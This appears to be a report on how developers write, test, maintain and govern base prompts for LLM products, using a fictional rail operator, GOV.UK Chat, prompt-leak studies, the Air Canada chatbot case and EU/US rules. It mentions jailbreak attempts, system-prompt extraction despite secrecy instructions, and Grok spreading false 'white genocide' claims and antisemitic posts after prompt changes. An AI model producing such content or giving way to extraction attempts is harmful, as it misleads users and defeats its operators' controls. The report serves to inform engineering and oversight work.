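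Tools need more caution than documents because some can change things. OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it only reads data, whether its actions can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Northmoor's timetable lookup would be low-risk, but its refund tool would be high-risk, so the software should pause for a check before running that tool.

GOV.UK Chat checks both the user's message and the model's answer. Code rejects any message that contains something like a phone number, email address or card number. The model then sorts the remaining messages, for example into greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. Another model call reviews the finished answer before the user sees it.

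The team tested the service with two groups of users before the wider release. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports these results:

- Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The team credits both its own work and better models, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.
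- The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Some people in the first pilot had phrased their questions ambiguously and received no answer, so the team let the assistant ask what they meant. If the 90% applies to answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).
- The checks stopped all 508 attempts at jailbreaking. Even so, the true success rate of such attempts could be as high as about 0.6% (3/508), and the count leaves out any attempt that nobody noticed.
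- An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Users were happier with faster ones in tests. Showing the text while the model is still writing would help, but the team would have to redesign some of its checks first.

### Assistants configured without code

Some builders never write software at all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* presented custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT for a particular purpose, as something anyone could build without coding. The builder fills in instructions, uploads files and selects features such as web search. The instructions act as the base prompt. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains how these assistants differ from applications that developers build on the API:

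| | Custom GPT | Application on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Inside ChatGPT | On the developer's website or service |
| Reference material | Uploaded files and connected services | Anything the developer's software can fetch |
| Users' conversations | Hidden from the builder | Pass through the developer's software |
| When a model retires | OpenAI switches to a similar one | The developer changes the model |

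A custom GPT would suit a Northmoor employee who wants help drafting notices, but not passengers, who would have to sign in to ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't let builders embed a GPT in a website. Northmoor could connect the GPT to its own payment system, where the payment rule would still apply, but it couldn't place its promise check between the model and the passenger.

OpenAI opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024, and the market grew very quickly. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), published that May, puts the number of custom GPTs at over three million and also covers three stores run by other companies. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) collected 334,000 custom GPTs. Most were in English, and builders made little use of OpenAI's categories. Many of the builders who promoted their GPTs on one outside store wanted to send people to their blogs or paid websites. They seem to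 have used their GPTs partly as advertising, though they may not be typical of all builders.

Custom GPTs replaced ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on that OpenAI discontinued in April 2024, according to Coursera's *ChatGPT plugins*. In April 2026, OpenAI offered businesses a successor to GPTs (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026), though The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reported that existing GPTs would stay for the time being. OpenAI has since scheduled their retirement for 11 December 2026 and is moving builders to a new kind of plugin.

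OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* sets a deadline of 28 February 2027 for some organisations. It also warns that custom actions, which connect a GPT to a builder's own software, don't transfer automatically. Builders who use them will have to set up and test a replacement.

### How common prompting is

Most of the teams in the best available study prompt an unmodified model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems that were in use or on trial.

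The study's headline figure, that 70% rely on prompting unmodified models, comes from 14 of the 20 teams interviewed, not from the survey. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers found the first teams through their own professional contacts.

Five teams used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for certain clients, and four of the five also used unmodified models. One team used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), most practitioners also preferred prompting because it was faster and cheaper.

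Products that must answer quickly may be an exception. Only four of the 20 teams had a firm limit on response time, and three of those four had changed a model's weights. Northmoor's passengers won't wait minutes for an answer either, so the 70% figure may overstate how often prompting alone is enough for an assistant like Northmoor's, though four cases are too few to settle this.

Of the 53 survey respondents who said how they write prompts, 34% wrote them entirely by hand, 45% wrote a draft and improved it with a model's help, and 9% used prompt optimisers. Just over half of the deployed agents had prompts under 500 tokens, but some exceeded 10,000. According to the interviews, the long prompts were mostly for products for outside customers, which needed more guardrails.

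Developers also choose how much of the surrounding software to write themselves. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own instead of using a framework, a ready-made library for connecting models to tools and data. GOV.UK Chat switched from a framework called LangChain to its own application. In the survey, however, 61% used a framework, so larger or more experienced teams may have the strongest preference for custom code.

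### What 407 base prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 base prompts from 62 vendors. The researchers merged four public collections maintained by volunteers, downloading the files in June and July 2026 and removing those that contained no instructions. Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts. Volunteers had extracted or reconstructed the other 376, and the researchers could not verify whether these were complete or accurate.

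The collections overlapped, and software found 29 groups of near-identical files. Counting each group once leaves 370 distinct texts, but the researchers included the duplicates in most counts. More than half of the files (210) came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results describe providers' own products at least as much as those of third parties.

To see what the prompts were about, Patsakis and colleagues had a program split each one into paragraph-like blocks and assign every block to the category whose typical words it matched best:

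| Category | Share of words | Closest match at Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% | Definition of the timetable tool |
| Format and style | 12.4% | Lines 4 and 5 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | None |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | Line 6, loosely |
| Identity | 2.9% | Line 1 |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% | None |
| Defences against instructions in outside text | 0.2% | None |
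| Other | 11.7% | Lines 2, 3 and 7 |

In a check of 48 blocks, six from each category, the classifier labeled 35 correctly, or 73%. It got four of the six right for both tools and safety. An automated method supplied the reference labels. The exact category percentages are therefore unreliable, but the large share for tools probably isn't an error. If a third of the words in that category belonged elsewhere, tools would still account for 39% of all words.

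The most emphatic rules, those with words such as "never" or "must not", had a similar focus, with 639 lines about tools and 56 about harmful content. One sentence can forbid a whole class of answers, while a tool may need a page of instructions. Providers also train safety into the model itself, so the smaller count doesn't show that vendors care little about safety.

### Overlap between competing products

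Some competing products share a good deal of text. Patsakis and colleagues took 95 representative prompts and compared every sequence of five consecutive words. Their containment measure is the share of one prompt's sequences that also occur in the other. If a prompt with 100 different sequences shares 50 of them with a prompt that has 200, containment is 50%. The pairs of vendors with the most shared text included:

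| Pair | Containment |
|---|---|
| Cline and RooCode, coding agents | 54% |
| Cline and Tencent's CodeBuddy, coding agents | 50% |
| Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants | 40% |
| RooCode and Tencent's CodeBuddy, coding agents | 31% |
| Google and Windsurf | 22% |
| Cursor and Same.dev | 20% |

RooCode began as an openly published copy of Cline's code, so overlap between the two is expected. In other cases, the texts alone can't show who copied from whom, or whether both drew on a common source.

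Several pairs of products from different vendors have similar instructions worded differently. The prompts of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, but shared almost no five-word sequences. So a competitor may be able to write a similar prompt without copying the original.

### Published and leaked versions

For five Claude models, the collections contained both the base prompt that Anthropic had published for its chat applications and a leaked version. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Multiplying the average lengths by the average shares gives a rough idea of the difference:

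| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | 34.5%, about 1,060 words | 8.9%, about 1,800 words |
| Tools and protocol | 17.1%, about 530 words | 57.2%, about 11,560 words |

The leaked prompts contain at least as much about safety as the published ones, but safety takes up a smaller share of them because they contain much more about tools. A reader who saw only the published prompts would be misled about what the model receives.

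For four of the models, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published text also appeared in the leaked version, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 38% did. High overlap is limited evidence that the leaked text is authentic, because anyone could have copied the published part and the overlap can't confirm the other 17,000 words. No other vendor in the collections had published prompts to compare.

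The published prompts also have reliable dates, so they give the best evidence of how prompts change:

| Series of prompts | Words added or removed per release | Net change per release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, published | 1,319 | 362 |
| Claude Opus, published | 1,424 | 585 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 | 2,878 |

Some of the net changes were probably reductions, because eight increases of 585 words would total 4,680, which is longer than any of the five published prompts in the comparison. The other possibility is that the researchers counted words differently. They attribute much of the turnover in the leaked series to differences in what people managed to extract, and warn against treating it as the product's real history.

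Long prompts also accumulate details that can go out of date. One 34,900-word prompt contained 922 dates, web addresses, version numbers and similar references. Many were repeats, with 753 mentions of model names covering 15 distinct names. Of the 407 files, 286 contained instructions to be both brief and thorough, though these may apply to different situations.

### What the developer owns

The corpus shows that base prompts are hard to keep secret. In the representative sample, 35 of the 62 vendors had some defence against misuse of the prompt, and most of these relied only on telling the model not to reveal it. Many of the prompts in the collections leaked despite this instruction. How often it works is unknown, because the collections leave out prompts that never leaked.

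A competitor who copied Northmoor's seven lines would gain little, because they would still lack access to the ticket records, the code for the payment rule, and what the developer had learned from passengers. The GOV.UK team, for example, has built sets of real questions with ideal answers, which it uses to test every change. A product that consists only of a prompt and a public model is much easier to copy.

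### What the developer depends on

The provider sets the price of the model. Suppose the software firm charges Northmoor £1,000 a month and pays the provider £400 of that. If the provider raised its price by 50%, the firm would pay £200 more, and the £600 it had left would shrink by a third. Firms whose products save expensive labour are less exposed to such increases. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running their models was negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and engineers whose time they saved.

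The provider also decides how long the models behind a product remain available. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Developers need to test their product again each time they replace a retired model, even if the base prompt stays the same.

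Developers who rely on a provider's building tools face further deadlines. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API to end in August 2026, and its evaluation platform, stored prompts and Agent Builder to end on 30 November. It told developers to move the stored prompts into their own code.

Developers may not notice some of the changes a provider makes. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. With a base prompt telling it to speak French, the model replied in French and still gave the right date. OpenAI had apparently inserted its own text above the developer's base prompt. If a provider changes such text, the developer's product could behave differently even though the developer changed nothing.

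A provider can also add a feature that does the same job as a customer's product. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that an update allowing ChatGPT to analyse PDF files had undercut many developers who sold the same function. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides students toward an answer instead of giving it. OpenAI said it had built the feature using custom instructions written with teachers and other education experts. This made OpenAI a competitor, with far more users, to any company selling a tutor that was mainly a good base prompt.

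Developers can reduce their dependence on a provider by making the model replaceable. GOV.UK Chat reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform, and its team designed the system to allow upgrades to new models as they appeared. Northmoor's firm could keep the base prompt, the documents and the checks in its own software and test a second provider's model from time to time. The firm can't stop a provider's general assistant from answering timetable questions with public data, but that assistant couldn't approve a refund without access to Northmoor's ticket records.

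## How do developers test and maintain a base prompt?

Suppose Northmoor wants shorter answers and cuts the limit in line 5 from 80 words to 40. The edit takes seconds, but it may also change what the answers include. The assistant might start leaving out the 28-day deadline when it answers questions about refunds, which would affect all passengers at once and cause some to apply too late.

Programmers catch such side effects with regression tests, a fixed set of inputs and expected results that they run after every change. If a test fails, they look for a bug. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) explains why prompts have to be tested differently. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. A change that improves the average also usually makes some answers worse, so a single failure is weak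 evidence of a problem with the prompt. Ma and colleagues recommend measuring results for each group of similar cases, such as refund questions, and tracking the versions of both the prompt and the model.

Small edits can have large effects, as Xie and colleagues found when they reordered examples. Lines in a prompt can also interact, as Jadhav and colleagues found in their tests.

### A limit of 25 words

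On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's base prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task required more detail. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, says the team had tested the line for several weeks and found no drop in performance on the evaluations it ran.

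Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code since early March. Two unrelated faults, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, explain the complaints that predated the new line. During the investigation, the team removed lines from the prompt and measured the effects, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, after four days. Developers who used the models through the API with their own base prompts were not affected.

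Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size. A drop on one evaluation out of many can be a coincidence. If a harmless line were tested on 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The drop appeared in two models, which makes coincidence less likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that one security company measured a 47% fall in code quality, but that figure doesn't separate the line's effect from those of the other two faults.

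Anthropic announced several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's base prompt.
- It will continue to measure the effect of each line, and has built tools that make changes easier to review.
- It will apply instructions written for one model only to that model. The word limit had also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
- If a change might make the model less capable, it will add a trial period and more evaluations, and release the change gradually.
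- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic's method of removing lines is called ablation. Northmoor could run its test questions once with the full prompt and seven more times, each with a different line missing. Comparing each of those seven runs with the full-prompt run shows what the missing line contributes when the other six are present.

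This can mislead when two lines do the same job. Line 3 ties refund terms to the company documents, and line 6 forbids improper promises. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Prompt | Improper refund promises |
|---|---|
| All seven lines | 1% |
| Without line 3 | 2% |
| Without line 6 | 2% |
| Without either | 15% |

A developer who removed only one line at a time might conclude that neither line matters much and delete both. Testing every pair would take another 21 runs, and testing every combination would take 128 in all, so Northmoor would probably test only the pairs that seem to overlap. A line can also do harm only when combined with others. Anthropic says its word limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

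### How many tasks a test needs

Say that an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and a new line lowers the true rate to 57%. The developer wants a test that detects this drop 80% of the time, which is the test's power. If the line has no effect, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time. If each prompt gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

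The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks per prompt, the test would detect the three-point drop only about 16% of the time. A harmful line can therefore pass several evaluations of ordinary size.

Running the same tasks under both prompts helps. With separate sets, one prompt may get easier tasks by luck. With shared tasks that kind of luck disappears, and only the tasks on which the two prompts get different results count. If d is the share of such tasks, then:

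n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 48.6%, as if the results were unrelated | 4,200 |
| 20% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 860 |

In the second row, 11.5% of tasks go from success to failure and 8.5% go the other way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave models optimised base prompts and found that only a minority of answers changed between right and wrong, so two prompts for the same model may well fall in the lower rows. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of different models and found that testing both models on the same tasks typically halves the variance, which would bring 4,200 down to about 2,100.

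Much of the remaining variance comes from the model's own randomness, and averaging several answers to each task reduces it. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which 969 shared tasks are enough to detect a three-point difference if the scores on a given task never vary. If they vary as much as Miller assumes in another example, a developer would need about 3,900 tasks with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten answers each. But the ten-answer test would take about 25,000 model calls across the two prompts, compared with 7,800 for the single-answer test. Repetition is therefore most useful when a developer has few test questions, as Northmoor would if it had only a few hundred real ones.

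Ten rewordings of one test question, such as a question about refunds, provide less evidence than ten separate questions. Miller found a similar effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the margin of error tripled after accounting for this grouping.

Detecting changes in rare failures also takes many tests. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of questions, detecting a rise in improper refund promises from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 questions per prompt. Northmoor could use fewer if it wrote questions likely to elicit such promises, but the failure rate on those questions wouldn't be the rate on ordinary passengers' questions.

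### When the model changes under the prompt

Providers often offer a model under both a general name, which they can switch to a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. By November 2023, OpenAI had updated the model behind the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" twice, and Ma and colleagues note that developers couldn't see the updates.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent test of ChatGPT-5, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, even though the API name stayed the same.

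Ma and colleagues studied how model updates affect particular prompts, using four prompts to detect toxic comments with five models from the GPT-3.5 family. On general web comments, one update lowered the simplest prompt's accuracy from 77% to 67% but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two examples from 73% to 77%. A prompt with detailed instructions was the best on these comments for the first four models but fell nearly nine points behind the one with examples on the fifth, so a developer using it would have had to switch prompts to keep the best results.

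Newer models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model that graded search results. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes updates at Tursio, whose software turns questions into database searches.

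| Update | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Grade search results, direct prompt | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Grade search results, prompt with a list of questions | 39% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Follow precise instructions | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.1 | Tursio's own tests | 100% | 98% |

The 3.9-point drop in the third row combines better and worse results. Xu and Wu found that 13.3% of the instruction-following prompts got clearly worse results and 6.7% got clearly better ones. The drop almost vanished when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Those differences wouldn't bother a passenger, but they could stop Northmoor's payment software from reading a ticket number.

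At Tursio, GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely but inferred less. For example, it no longer sorted results by date when a question merely implied this. The team handled updates with a routine:

1. Run a set of test questions on the new model.
2. Rewrite the prompts that fail, with the help of the provider's prompting guide.
3. Repeat until every question passes.
4. Run the older regression tests, and add new test questions if any of these fail.

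Prompts with explicit rules and examples brought GPT-4.1's success rate on the tests back to 100%. Because the team rewrote the prompts until the tests passed, the rate on new questions could be lower.

Some prompts still work very well after a change of model. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tested ten alternatives, nearly all with the old prompt unchanged, and seven answered clearly more questions correctly than Haiku. They also rewrote the prompt five ways for one of the new models, but no version clearly improved results across both test sets. Haiku was a small model from 2024, so its successors may simply have been good enough to do well with its prompt.

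Casey and colleagues also had to check their grader. Their best automatic grader, a language model, accepted about 38% of the wrong answers in a sample from the company's own test. They used human-graded answers to estimate these errors and account for them in the comparison.

Developers can't easily predict which answers a model update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, and found none that worked across all tasks.

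### Retirement dates

Choosing a fixed model version protects a developer from silent updates, but only until the provider shuts that version down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects on GitHub replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimated that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. In the raw data, the median delay across all replacements was 39 days.

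Not all of these applications had broken. Of the late replacements that Kim's reviewers examined, 40% repaired a failure, 45% mentioned no failure and most of the rest were cleanup. Many small projects on GitHub have few users, so commercial developers may react faster. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, about 14% of replacements came late, compared with 86% for Claude 3 Haiku, which had 60 days' notice. But moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

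Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. Developers mentioned changing a prompt in only 8% of model replacements, and mentioned an evaluation or regression tests in 4.5%. Some may have run tests without saying so, but many probably just changed the model's name.

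### How prompts accumulate lines

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers made 440 additions and 129 removals. Only 22% of the notes accompanying the changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were little more than "Update prompts". The researchers confirmed 15 cases in which an edit introduced a contradiction. For example, one prompt contained an instruction to make chapters "not short" and a later addition, "Keep it short!"

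Of 101 candidate projects, only seven had tests or example inputs suitable for checking whether an edit had worked. The answers changed as intended in four of these, didn't change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one.

Anthropic's published base prompts for its Claude chat application show why lines come and go. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the versions of February and April 2026. The changes included:

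| Change | Instruction | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly" | The new model no longer overuses them |
| Removed | Donald Trump is the current US president | The model's training knowledge now runs to January 2026 |
| Added | Keep answers focused and concise | The new model writes at length |
| Added | Search for a suitable tool before claiming to lack an ability | The application seems to have gained a tool search |
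| Added | Give no precise diet or exercise figures to users who show signs of disordered eating | A new safety rule |

The comparison leaves out the tool descriptions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The request for concise answers appeared on the same day as Claude Code's word limit and had a similar aim, but gave no word count. Anthropic hasn't published an ablation of that request, so we can't tell whether the looser wording avoided the loss.

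Some lines therefore correct a habit of one model, while others state a fact or a policy. A developer who doesn't record which lines are which will hesitate to delete any. If Northmoor noted why it added each line and which test questions had failed without it, it could remove the line and try those questions on a new model. If the new model passed, Northmoor could delete the line for good.

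## Who is responsible for a base prompt, and who may see it?

Suppose Northmoor's assistant tells a passenger that an expired day ticket qualifies for a refund. The model may have failed to follow line 6, the software firm may have left an old refund policy in the request, or the provider may have inserted a message that changed the answer. The passenger can't tell which happened. The companies may not know either, because each sees only part of the prompt stack.

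| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, its own inserted messages, model updates | Whether Northmoor's refund policy is current |
| Software firm | Base prompt, documents, external guardrails | What the provider inserted or changed |
| Northmoor | Refund policy, choice of supplier, its website | The exact prompt, unless its contract gives it access |
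| Passenger | The question | Everything above the question |

These gaps make it hard to divide blame among the companies. They matter less to the passenger's claim, because the passenger dealt only with Northmoor.

### The Air Canada refund

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights in both directions and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

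The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal as a small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

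The chatbot probably wasn't a language model. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that its development predated generative AI. The tribunal heard no evidence about this. A press report reproduced on downes.ca describes the airline's investment in AI for customer service but doesn't show what this chatbot ran on.

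The case therefore didn't test who is responsible for a base prompt, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, the tribunal's reasoning covers any information on a company's website, so it would apply to Northmoor's assistant. The standard was reasonable care, so Northmoor's test records and promise check could help its defence.

A warning that the assistant makes mistakes might help too. Sookman (2024), a lawyer who analyzed the ruling, notes that Air Canada did not appear to rely on disclaimers on its website. In National Magazine, Sookman asks whether customers can reasonably rely on a system they know is unreliable. But Northmoor put the assistant on its site so that passengers would rely on it, and a court might find that reliance reasonable despite a small notice.

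Northmoor could also try to recover the money from its suppliers. Lawyers quoted in the magazine said Canadian courts had not yet decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. A supplier would probably reply that Northmoor had configured or tested the product badly. Northmoor's contract with the software firm may well settle the dispute, so it should specify who keeps the refund policy up to date and who tests the prompt after a model update.

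### Three changes to Grok's prompt

Responsibility can be unclear even inside one company. xAI trains the Grok models and also writes the base prompt for the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. In 2025 it gave explanations for three episodes:

| Month | What changed, according to xAI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users found the line and xAI removed it |
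| May | Someone made an unauthorised change that directed Grok's answer on a political topic | Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa |
| July | A code update brought back old instructions | Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the update stayed live for 16 hours |

The February episode is good evidence for openness. Fortune (2025) reports that users could read Grok's prompt at the time, and that an xAI engineer credited them with pointing out the line.

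According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever edited Grok's prompt in May got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to add checks to prevent this, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review and comment on every prompt change.

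The July episode showed how such a promise can fail. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Musk at first said that Grok had been too compliant with users, but xAI later blamed its own instructions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had used ablations to identify three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The two explanations are compatible, since a hateful user can easily lead a bot told to match the tone of a post.

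However, Willison found that the line about political correctness wasn't in xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. Northmoor could avoid a similar gap by saving the exact text its software sends with each request, since the file that staff edit may differ from that text.

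### When EU law treats an adapter as a provider

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it. Model providers must document the model, give developers information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Northmoor would have to consider the act if it offered its assistant to passengers in an EU country.

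A company that modifies another company's model can become a model provider itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale.

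Writing a base prompt involves no training, so it doesn't normally make Northmoor a model provider. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't either. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens come to 1.5 million tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights and training takes about six operations per weight and token, then:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁶ = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 37,000 times less than the threshold of a third of 10²³. A company that crossed it would take on a model provider's duties only for its own modification.

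Northmoor could still count as the provider of an AI system because it offers the assistant under its own name. For an assistant that answers questions about fares, the main duty is to make sure passengers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026.

A prompt that changes what a system is for can bring much heavier legal duties. Suppose Northmoor instructs a general office assistant to rank applicants for driving jobs. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and anyone who gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. Northmoor would have to manage risks, keep technical records, arrange human oversight and assess the system before using it, even though it had changed only the prompt. The assistant's original maker would have to supply Northmoor with information, unless it had clearly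 ruled out high-risk uses.

The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest, so a company planning such a system should check which date is in force.

### System prompts in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Providers who follow its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, should write a specification of how the model should behave. The specification includes the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Providers should give it to the people who evaluate the model, but they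 need not publish it.

Neumann and colleagues point out that the code doesn't address the layers of instruction that companies add along the way. It also doesn't require version numbers, a record of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. An evaluator could therefore test a model with a prompt that the provider replaces a week later. The code doesn't cover Northmoor's seven lines, because Northmoor doesn't provide the model.

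### What US agencies may ask for

In the United States, the rules that most directly mention system prompts are about government purchasing. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. A vendor can support its claim to neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

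The order makes an exception for partisan judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. A vendor might therefore be allowed to include an openly displayed instruction that would break the rule if hidden.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued a memorandum with the details. At a minimum, vendors must supply summary documents about the model, the system or its data. These usually leave out the system prompt. Agencies may ask for more information in four areas. The memorandum mentions system prompts in three of them (the model's training, the controls a business adds, and changes by third parties) but not in the fourth, model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues take this omission as a sign that the government assumes reading the prompt is enough.

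Neither document regulates sales to private customers. But if Northmoor's software firm sold an assistant to a US agency, the agency could ask about both the firm's base prompt and the model provider's.

Few other governments have addressed system prompts in any detail. The same researchers found eight relevant documents worldwide, including the three from the EU and the US. Under a British ethics framework, public bodies should document their system prompts, and an Australian agency places prompts under change control in a trial of AI for assessing procurement bids.

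### A review of 287 papers

To see whether research supports these policies, Neumann and colleagues reviewed claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. They found 923 records from 2022 to 2025, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. They then sorted the claims by goal, and by whether the instructions were supposed to help or hinder it. They arrived at eight goals:

| Goal | A claim that prompts help | A claim that they don't |
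|---|---|---|
| Alignment with chosen values | Stated values reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones a developer adds |
| Accessibility | People can change behaviour by editing text | They can't predict what an edit will do |
| Adaptability | One model can serve many fields and roles | Models lose track of rules in long conversations |
| Performance | Specific instructions raise accuracy | Long prompts add delay and cost |
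| Stability | Ranked layers keep behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow the lower layer |
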